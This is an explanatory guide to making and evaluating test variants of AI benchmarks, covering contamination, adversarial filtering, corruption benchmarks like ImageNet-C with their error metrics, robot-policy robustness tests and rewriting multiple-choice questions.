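# How to make and judge test variants of AI benchmarks

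## What test variants are and which kind to make

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to measure what AI systems can do, compare them and track progress. A test variant is a new item, derived from an existing one or generated by a program, that is used to check a benchmark result under changed conditions. If a model solves a word problem but fails the same problem with different numbers, its first answer was weaker evidence that it can do arithmetic than it seemed. Variants range from a question with typos to a new video-game level generated by an algorithm, as in Procgen, a set of games for training and testing agents. Which kind to make depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

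### Items, gold labels and test distributions

A benchmark item consists of an input, such as a question or a photograph, and a gold label, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a fixed benchmark as inputs, expected outputs and a scoring function that compares a model's output with the expected one. The comparison is trivial for a multiple-choice question. A programming task usually has a set of automated tests instead of a gold label, and a solution counts as correct if it passes them.

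Gold labels can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. The auditors examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore due to errors in the tests, which serve as the benchmark's gold labels. Variants made from these problems inherit the errors.

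Nobody runs a benchmark to learn about its particular items. They serve as a sample from a test distribution, meaning the whole population of items that could have come up, each with its probability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the standard account. For a model $f$, a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, and a test set $S$ of $n$ items, the true error and the test error are

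$$L_{\mathcal D}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}[f(x)\neq y],\qquad L_S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf 1[f(x)\neq y].$$

The true error can't be measured directly, so researchers use the test error as an estimate. With 10,000 randomly drawn items, the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point on either side of that estimate. This guarantee holds only if the model is independent of the items in $S$. Even then, it applies only to the distribution the items came from, and performance on that distribution may be a poor measure of the ability named in the benchmark's title.

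### Why one score on a fixed test can mislead

An annotation artifact is an unintended pattern in a dataset that lets a model find the answer without using the skill being tested. The classic example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the dataset SNLI after seeing each premise. They often added "not" or "nobody" to contradict the premise, and used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", to write something true.

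Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the SNLI hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3%, but it scored 67.0%. They then split the test items into an easy part, which the classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The full model may not have used the same cues, since hypotheses without stock phrases may also be harder in themselves, but the gap casts doubt on the 86.5% as a measure of inference ability. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment with hypotheses written by language models, and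 classifiers that never saw a premise again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's text also did better on other models' text than on SNLI, so text from different models may contain similar cues.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues distinguish exact copies from syntactic ones, which differ in punctuation, synonyms or sentence structure. They count both as contamination, though they acknowledge that including syntactic copies is disputed. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) also examines semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning as a test item but different wording. It found them throughout the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public, although the developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training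 on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. With a set of programming problems, however, the gain carried over to a second programming benchmark. Training on duplicates of some items also raised accuracy on held-out items from the same benchmark. Contamination can therefore raise scores even on new items written in the same style, and the paper recommends reporting results on a control benchmark from the same domain alongside those on the target benchmark.

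Overfitting to particular items can happen with no leak at all. Developers change a model, look at the test score and keep the change if the score went up, and after enough rounds the model suits those items better than it suits the distribution. To see how much this matters, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-classification benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With $S'$ for the new test set and $\mathcal D'$ for the distribution behind it, they broke the difference up:

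$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})+(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})+(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The adaptivity gap, $L_S-L_{\mathcal D}$, is how far the test error has moved from the true error because of tuning on the old test set. The distribution gap, $L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'}$, arises when the new items are systematically harder or easier than the old ones. The remaining term is sampling error, which is far too small here to explain the drop.

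The newest models lost the least accuracy even though they had gone through the most tuning, which suggests that tuning didn't cause the drop. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by picking only the easiest candidates. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, from 2019, also found little evidence of substantial overfitting from repeated use of a test set, across more than a hundred contests on the competition site Kaggle. Critics often complain of overfitting to benchmarks, as Hardt (2025) records in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but the evidence that it comes from reusing test sets is weak.

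Language models differ because their training data can contain the test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a new version of the grade-school word problem benchmark GSM8K, from scratch. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and whole model families showed this pattern. Models that gave the GSM8K test items a higher probability also tended to drop more. Difficulty does not explain the drop, since people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. The leading models of 2024 lost little, though, and a model can have real ability even when memorization has inflated its score. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

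### One word problem and its variants

The source item is the item that a variant is made from. One example is a GSM8K problem that *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses to illustrate eight ways of altering a question. Shortened, it reads: "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she earn a day?" The gold label is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18.

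| Method | What becomes of the problem | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Janet's dukcs lay 16 egs a day. She eats 3, bakes wiht 4, and sells teh rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she eran a day? | 18 |
| Paraphrase | Janet collects 16 duck eggs daily. Breakfast takes 3, muffins take 4, and every egg left over brings in 2 dollars. What are her daily earnings? | 18 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The source item, plus: Her neighbour's 5 hens lay 12 eggs a week. | 18 |
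| New numbers | The ducks lay 20 eggs; she eats 5, bakes with 6, and charges 3 dollars. | 27 |
| Added step | She also puts 2 eggs in a hair mask before selling the rest. | 14 |
| Program | The ducks lay *n* eggs; she eats *a*, bakes with *b*, and charges *p* dollars. The program draws the four values. | (*n* − *a* − *b*) × *p* |
| Kept because a model got it wrong | She eats 3, bakes with a quarter of the day's eggs, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. | 18 |

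Typing errors, paraphrases and added irrelevant sentences are answer-preserving changes. They take little work because the gold label carries over, and they also work outside text. ImageNet-C, for example, applies noise and blur to photographs and keeps the labels. The maker still has to check that each change leaves the answer the same. A typo that turns 16 into 61 changes the answer to a sum, and Li and colleagues found that some of the supposedly irrelevant sentences GPT-4 added changed the answer too.

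A model that has memorized "18" as the answer to the Janet's ducks problem will pass any answer-preserving variant similar enough to trigger that answer. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. Its pipeline is meant to rewrite a problem's story while keeping the numbers and answer fixed. In some rejected variants, the numbers had changed and the original answer was no longer correct, but models sometimes gave it anyway.

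An edit that changes the correct answer keeps a model from passing by repeating the original answer. If the problem now has 20 eggs, for example, 18 is wrong. Each edited item needs a new gold label, which a person or a program must work out. Li and colleagues go further and delete a necessary fact, such as the number of eggs, so the right response is to point out that the problem can't be solved as written.

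Wholly new items have no source item. People can write them, as they did for GSM1k, or a generator can produce them at random, using a seed (a number that fixes which item comes out) so that others can reproduce them. The duck program is a borderline case, since every problem it produces needs the same two subtractions and one multiplication. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks written as functions, arguing that new numbers in an old problem cover only a tiny part of the space of problems. A generator can also run out of new problems. If *n* runs from 11 to 30 and the other three values from 1 to 5, the duck program has 2,500 distinct problems, and a few thousand draws in a model's training data would include a good share of them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues want a generator to have a low collision rate, their term for the overlap between two of its runs.

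The last row of the table preserves the answer just as a paraphrase does. What sets it apart is how it got into the test. Suppose someone tries ten rewordings on a model and keeps the only one that the model fails, because it takes a quarter of the 13 eggs left after breakfast. The model whose mistakes decide what enters is the adversary model. When software does the selecting, the procedure is adversarial filtering, the method behind SWAG, a set of questions about what happens next in a scene. When people write items while seeing whether the model errs, it is adversarial data collection. (A reader who objects that "the day's eggs" could well mean the 13 has found the standing danger of both: a search for failures also turns up defective items.)

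A model's error rate estimates $L_{\mathcal D}$ when the items are sampled without regard to any model, but not when they are chosen for their difficulty to a model. In that case, the error rate depends on how hard the maker searched. In GSM-SEM, for example, the pipeline can check each candidate variant on three models that take no part in the main evaluation. At a moderate setting, 14 model configurations lost on average 8.5% of their GSM8K accuracy on one set of combined variants and 13.5% on another. At the strictest setting, which discards every variant that all three checking models solve, the average loss on such combinations was about 28%. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, a platform on which people try to fool models, defend searching for failures, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average for systems that deal with people in critical settings.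 That is a good reason to collect such items, but the resulting error rate does not estimate the rate a user will meet.

### Matching the family to the question

| Evaluator's question | Family of methods | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it survive bad input? | Corruption of the input | Low; a script does the damage and the labels stay | Damage that destroys the information needed to answer |
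| Did it memorize the test? | Rewriting, above all with a new answer | Moderate; people must check wording and labels | A harder question that passes for evidence of memorization |
| Does it generalize to unseen cases? | Generation by a program or a language model; new items by hand | High to set up a generator, then low per item; high throughout by hand | Items all of one narrow type, or faulty labels in bulk |
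| Where does it fail, among many candidates? | Filtering against an adversary model | Moderate; needs a large pool and many model runs | A test shaped by one model's quirks |
| Where does it fail in ways nobody listed? | People writing items that a model gets wrong | High, and rising as models improve | Ambiguous or mislabelled items |

Published figures show how much human work variants can take. People had to revise 18.85% of the variations that GPT-4 wrote for GSM-Plus. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 handwritten problems. Of these, 1,419 remained after a second person tried to solve them, and 1,205 remained after an audit and the matching of answer sizes. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, an inference dataset that Kiela and colleagues build on, crowd workers produced a verified model error in fewer than one attempt in ten.

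A change in difficulty is the problem that most often makes conclusions from test variants unreliable. Chen and colleagues say a method should keep the complexity of its items stable, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects contamination or harder questions. They concede that there are no good general measures of complexity. Giving both the source items and the variants to people is a workable check. People scored 96.77% on the source items and 98.75% on the GSM-Plus variants, while GPT-4 fell from 93.25% to 85.58%.

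Whether a model appears robust can depend on the kind of variant used to test it. Across the 14 configurations that Singh and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points on paraphrases, 2.4 on GSM-Symbolic, which swaps names and numbers through templates, and 5.4 on GSM-Plus. When they also rewrote the stories of the GSM-Plus items, the average drop was 13.5 points. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort would have appeared robust on paraphrases alone, where it lost 0.07 points, but it lost 9.09 on the rewritten GSM-Plus items.

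### Fixed, generated, adaptive and interactive tests

How to give items to the model is a separate choice from how to make them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, distinguishes four protocols. In a fixed protocol, every system gets the same tasks. Under procedural generation, the evaluator creates new tasks for each system at test time, from a distribution set in advance. An adaptive protocol picks the next task based on how the system did on earlier ones, such as by raising the difficulty after a correct answer. In an interactive protocol, a person steers the test as it runs.

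Most benchmarks are fixed because, as Burden and colleagues explain, a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the systems when conditions are constant. Corrupted images and rewritten questions are normally published as a file, so they are fixed too, as is a generator's output once someone publishes it as a dataset. The duck program counts as procedural generation only if the evaluator runs it again for each model. Two models then answer different questions, so the evaluator needs enough draws for chance differences between the question sets to average out. Singh and colleagues offer both forms, with a pipeline that can be run again and three released datasets that can leak into training data like any others.

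Tests built from adversarially chosen items are easy to misclassify. A filtered dataset's items are chosen using an adversary model, but every later model is tested on the same items, so the test is fixed rather than adaptive. Dynabench is interactive while people are writing items against a live model. Once a round closes and other researchers score their own models on its items, those items are also a fixed test, and just as open to contamination as any other.

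## Corrupting the input while keeping the answer

A corruption is an answer-preserving change that damages the input, for instance with noise, blur or typing errors. Benchmark items tend to be cleaner than what a model receives in use, where people send dark photographs and misspelled questions. Evaluators can estimate the resulting loss of accuracy by testing the model on a corrupted copy of the benchmark. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the ImageNet photographs. Later tests have largely followed its method, in which an evaluator chooses the types of damage, sets their strength, checks that people can still answer, applies the damage to held-out data, and compares the model's errors with those of a reference model.

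### Building the corrupted test set

The list of corruption types should come from the place where the model will work. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions,

$$\mathbb E_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

where each corruption $c$ counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. Those frequencies are hard to know, and ImageNet-C gives equal weight to 15 types in four groups.

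| Group | Corruption types | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, time of day |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, stretching, enlargement, file compression |

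*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes this list for leaving out occlusions, translations and rotations. How much the omission matters depends on the use. For example, a warehouse robot whose camera is often half covered needs a test with occlusion but doesn't need one with snow.

Severity is the strength of a corruption on a stated scale. ImageNet-C has five levels for each of its 15 corruption types, so every photograph appears in 75 damaged versions. Some corruptions also vary at random, such as fog, which is generated anew for each image, so a script that applies them should fix its random seed. The same level is not equally hard for every type. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, misclassified 81.9% of the foggy images and 56.5% of those with altered brightness.

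The strongest levels of corruption may destroy the information needed to answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their range as running from negligible to "pulverizing", and they report no test of people on the corrupted images. They cite earlier work in which human vision coped with noise and blur better than neural networks did, but that doesn't establish that people can name the object in every level-five image. An evaluator can check this by showing a sample from every level to people who haven't seen the clean images, and so don't already know the answers, and dropping the levels at which they fail.

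The benchmark's developers then apply the corruptions to held-out data, which for ImageNet-C means the ImageNet validation images. Model developers should not train on the tested corruptions either, because such augmentation (adding altered copies to the training data) would inflate the estimate of robustness to new damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four other corruption types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They note that they saved all the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Saving the clean images the same way would remove that difference from the comparison.

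### Corruption error and its relative version

Fog does more damage than a change in brightness, so a plain average of errors would depend mostly on the hardest types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, for which they chose AlexNet. With $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

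The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. A value below 100% means the tested model made fewer errors than the reference model.

Suppose a model's errors on blur are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% at the five levels, and the reference model's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 250 and 350, so the corruption error is 250/350 = 71%. That looks like a large gain in robustness, but the model may simply be better at recognizing objects, damaged or not. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's error on clean images at every level:

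$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

If the clean errors are 24% and 43%, the numerator is 250 − 5 × 24 = 130 and the denominator is 350 − 5 × 43 = 135. The relative error is 130/135 = 96%, so most of the apparent robustness comes from better clean accuracy.

Subtraction also has a weakness, because a poor model has less accuracy to lose. In the example, blur lowers the model's accuracy by 26 points on average, from 76% to 50%, and the reference model's by 27 points, from 57% to 30%. The two look about equally robust when one subtracts, but division shows that the model keeps 66% of its clean accuracy and the reference model keeps 53%. This difference is a good reason to publish the raw errors next to any summary.

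The first ImageNet-C results show how far the two measures can diverge. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

These networks are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the drop in accuracy caused by corruption grew slightly. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but did better on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy doesn't fully explain performance on corrupted images.

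Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, which tests whether a prediction stays the same through a series of tiny changes. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the image slides sideways one pixel at a time, for example, or slowly brightens. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability for a perturbation $p$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

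A model's flip probability is how often its prediction changes between neighbouring frames of a sequence. For ResNet-18, it was 15.6% when the scale of the image changed. In noise sequences, the frames don't build on each other, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate. Flip probability can be measured on unlabelled photographs because it doesn't need correct labels, but a model that repeats one wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score.

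### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural changes?

A low mCE would be more useful if it also predicted accuracy on photographs that differ naturally from the old ones, such as those with new scenes, other cameras or unusual angles. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings, including 38 kinds of image corruption and several sets of unmodified photographs and video frames. They ran the corruptions both in memory and from saved files because JPEG compression had distorted earlier comparisons.

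They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. If one model falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another from 90% to 76%, the second is still more accurate, though it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed one, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the changed set that one would expect from a model's standard accuracy. They fitted $\beta$ to 78 models trained without any special robustness technique. For these models the fit was very close, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, and 0.95 on ObjectNet, which contains objects in a variety of scenes.

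The correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness was 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. It was higher on two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, but even a correlation of 0.61 explains little more than a third of the variation between models. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural changes better than the average over all corruptions did. But training on those two did not make models substantially more robust to new datasets, so the link is probably not causal. More training data was the only measure that helped on several natural datasets, and it helped only slightly. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

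Two closely related papers came out at about the same time as the final version. Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 40 models on the same natural changes and, by Taori and colleagues' account, reached similar conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues posed the more serious challenge. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and found that training on synthetically altered images did help there. Taori and colleagues checked this and agreed. The new training method, combined with an older one, put a model 11.2 points above its expected accuracy, though the best model with extra data was 29.1 points above.

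The two results are compatible because training on synthetically corrupted images can help with some natural changes even if an average corruption score generally predicts accuracy on new photographs poorly. All the evidence comes from image classifiers from 2020 or earlier. A corruption test is still right for a system that will encounter that corruption, and Taori and colleagues explicitly did not want their findings used to argue against such work. An evaluator who wants to know how a system handles new places or cameras needs photographs from them.

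### Typing, speech-recognition and scanning errors

Realism matters for text too. Belinkov and Bisk, cited by Taori and colleagues, compared synthetic and natural errors in words and found that robustness to one carried over only partly to the other. A script that swaps letters at random makes many mistakes that no typist would make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that places errors based on each language's keyboard layout and the habits of ten-finger typing. People then judged whether the errors looked real. Both small and large models lost accuracy under these errors, and adding more solved examples to the prompt did not make them more robust.

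The severity of typing errors is usually measured by the share of characters altered, which understates the share of words damaged. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test for robots that follow written instructions, deletes, inserts or substitutes characters with a probability of 3%, 10% or 24%. If each character is at risk independently, a five-letter word survives intact 86% of the time at the first level, 59% at the second and 25% at the third.

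Chen and colleagues say this corruption also resembles speech-recognition errors, but random letter changes imitate those poorly. Speech-recognition software normally outputs real words, so its mistakes look more like "docks" for "ducks" or "fifty" for "fifteen". Scanning software confuses similar shapes and may read "m" as "rn" or the digit 1 as the letter "l". The most direct way to get realistic errors is to use the real tools. For speech, a person or a voice program reads the items aloud over background noise and a recognizer transcribes them. For scans, the evaluator prints the items, copies them badly and runs text-recognition software on the result.

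Errors of either kind can change the answer, just as a typo can by turning 16 into 61. For example, a speech recognizer may transcribe "sixteen" as "sixty". The script can leave numbers, units, names and the word "not" unchanged, but this makes the test milder than real use. Otherwise, someone has to solve each corrupted item without seeing the original to check that the answer still holds.

Text noise can also change which model receives a question. Some services use a router to choose among several models for each query. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, tested whether rewritten versions of a query, including ones with typos, still went to the same model. Routers that compare a query with its nearest neighbours among earlier queries became unstable, while routers that prompt a language model stayed consistent. The test measures only the choice of model,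 so checking correctness requires a separate test of the whole service.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images of two multiple-choice benchmarks. It applied 42 of them at three severities and the other 7 as either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it doesn't establish how the leading closed models would do.

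On MMBench, where the answer usually depends on the image, the models scored between 85% and 91% with clean images. Most mild corruptions lowered scores by one point or less. A few lowered them far more, and how bad an image looked to a person didn't reliably predict which ones. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered them by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from distortions of shape. Resampling matters in practice because software often resizes images before a model receives them.

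Many questions can be answered without the image, from the wording alone. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model with the image removed. They call the difference from clean accuracy the visual gain, and they divide the drop under corruption by it:

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}.$$

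At 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image. The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On MMBench, the model Qwen3-VL-8B lost 30.2 points in its worst setting, or 63% of its visual gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of professional-level questions, its worst loss was only 9.0 points, but that was 79% of its visual gain of 11.4 points. The 79% figure is less certain because it rests on 532 questions, which puts the standard error of a single accuracy at about two points, and because the worst of 133 settings will look bad partly by chance.

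Some of the on-or-off changes are doubtful as corruptions because they can change the correct answer. Turning an image upside down can do this when the question asks what is above what, and inverting the colours does it when the question is "What colour is the bus?". Turning the image upside down lowered scores on MMBench more than 39 of the 42 strongest corruptions did, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points. Saxena and colleagues take the first result as a sign that models have strong expectations about orientation, but the scoring keeps the original labels, so an unknown share of both losses may be correct answers marked wrong.

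Accuracy can also fail to reveal damage from corruption. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models under 19 corruption types at five severities and examined how each model spread its probability over the answer options. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making that spread worse, because some wrong answers flipped to right ones without stable support. The study used items selected because their predictions respond to corruption, so the results are not error rates for ordinary images. High accuracy on clean inputs doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites MMRobustBench, a benchmark with 14 visual corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

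### Robot policies

A robot policy is the model that turns what a robot perceives into movements. Current policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Many score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied these tasks in seven ways and tested ten policies. The changes to sensor noise and lighting resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, while moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose alters the situation without damaging the input. The table shows the success rates of three of the policies, in percent.

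| Policy | Original | Sensor noise | Lighting | Camera position | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

Three policies that score within three points of each other on the original tasks differ by more than 50 points under noise. But for most of the ten policies, changes to the camera and the starting pose hurt performance more than noise did.

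Reworded instructions seemed to do little harm, which made Fei and colleagues suspicious. They gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks. Then they changed the target, asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. The model had withstood the rewording because it was ignoring the instructions. A model can do well on any corruption test by ignoring the corrupted input, so the evaluator should also run it with that input removed entirely, as Saxena and colleagues did with images. If the score stays high, a small loss under corruption is no evidence of robustness.

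LIBERO-MOR extends the method with 22 perturbations that also cover joint sensors, delayed commands and physical surroundings. Each perturbation has three severities, with 200 runs at each. The seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean runs and in 40% to 63% of perturbed ones. As motion blur got stronger, the success rate of the policy π0.5 fell from 97% to 65.0%, 34.5% and then 0.5%, which is what one would expect from real damage.

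Other results there don't fit that pattern. JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible, cut the success rate of the policy GR00T-N1.7 from 95.0% to 61.5%, yet at the much harsher qualities of 50 and 20 the rate was 67.0% and 65.0%. The mildest noise, blur, shadow and lighting changes all lowered it to between 62% and 67%. π0.5's success rate rose from 75.5% to 93.0% as the number of irrelevant objects in the scene increased from one to five. Chen and colleagues suggest that such reversals may come from chance, interactions with particular tasks or incidental benefits. Another possibility is that something else differs between the clean and perturbed runs, since GR00T-N1.7 lost about 30 points almost regardless of the damage. A run with the corruption code switched on at zero strength would show whether this is the case. Until someone does one, the drop from clean to mild is less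 trustworthy than the differences between severities.

Newer policies do better on LIBERO-Plus. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports success rates for its own method of 84.0% under sensor noise and 98.3% under changed lighting, compared with 79.0% and 92.7% for the best of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested on the finished benchmark. The new method reached 69.7% with a moved camera, against an earlier best of 65.1%, and 66.0% with a different starting pose, against 46.2%. Progress on one kind of change need not extend to the others. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a method that makes a policy much less sensitive to visual changes but leaves it weak on reworded instructions and new starting poses.

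## Rewriting existing questions

A rewritten question should read as if it could have been in the original benchmark. Before rewriting a question, the evaluator has to decide what a good model should do with the new version. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020), a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering, defines three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple, purpose-written items with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as using a different city name in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "The crew was rude" to a review should not make a model rate the review as more positive.

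Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text because they compare two outputs of the same model. But a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test. Researchers who rewrite benchmarks therefore usually keep a gold label for every item and compare accuracy before and after the rewrite. A drop in accuracy may mean that the model relied on the old wording, or that the rewrite made the question harder or invalid. Larger edits make these explanations harder to tell apart.

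### Answer order and format

The smallest edit is to reorder the answer options without changing the question. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks A for the rest. It scores 100% if the right answer is always A, 60% if it is never A, and 70% if the right answers are spread evenly. A drop after reordering therefore suggests that the model tends to pick certain positions or has memorized the letter of the right answer. Averaging scores over several orders removes the effect of favoring certain positions.

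*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) also changes the answer options, replacing a wrong one with "None of these", "All of the above" or a combination such as "Both A and B". In one example, a model correctly answered that an astronomical signal came from cold atomic gas, then switched to "All of the above" when that became option D. The edit had also moved the other options, so the example doesn't show which change misled the model.

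Another version replaces the right option with "None of these", which becomes the gold label. This is sound only if every remaining option is plainly wrong. Many exam questions ask for the best or most likely answer, and once the best option is gone, the second best could reasonably be judged correct.

Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that changes to formatting alone, such as layout and punctuation, could move accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites this result as a reason to test formatting again. In the new test, on grade-school word problems, three of the four models did as well on the reformatted problems as on the originals. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, lost about eight points. Such a drop is little evidence of weak mathematical ability, but it shows that models need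 to be compared using the same format.

Whether a change affects only formatting depends on the material. Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) altered programs written in COBOL, an old business programming language, to test software that translates them into Java (*Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*). Moving a COBOL line a few spaces to the right has no effect if the line stays within its zone of columns, while indentation in Python is part of the program's logic. One of their scripts, meant only to capitalize names, sometimes also moved line breaks because it had to convert the program to another layout and back. Running the conversion without capitalizing the names would show how much of the measured effect comes from the conversion.

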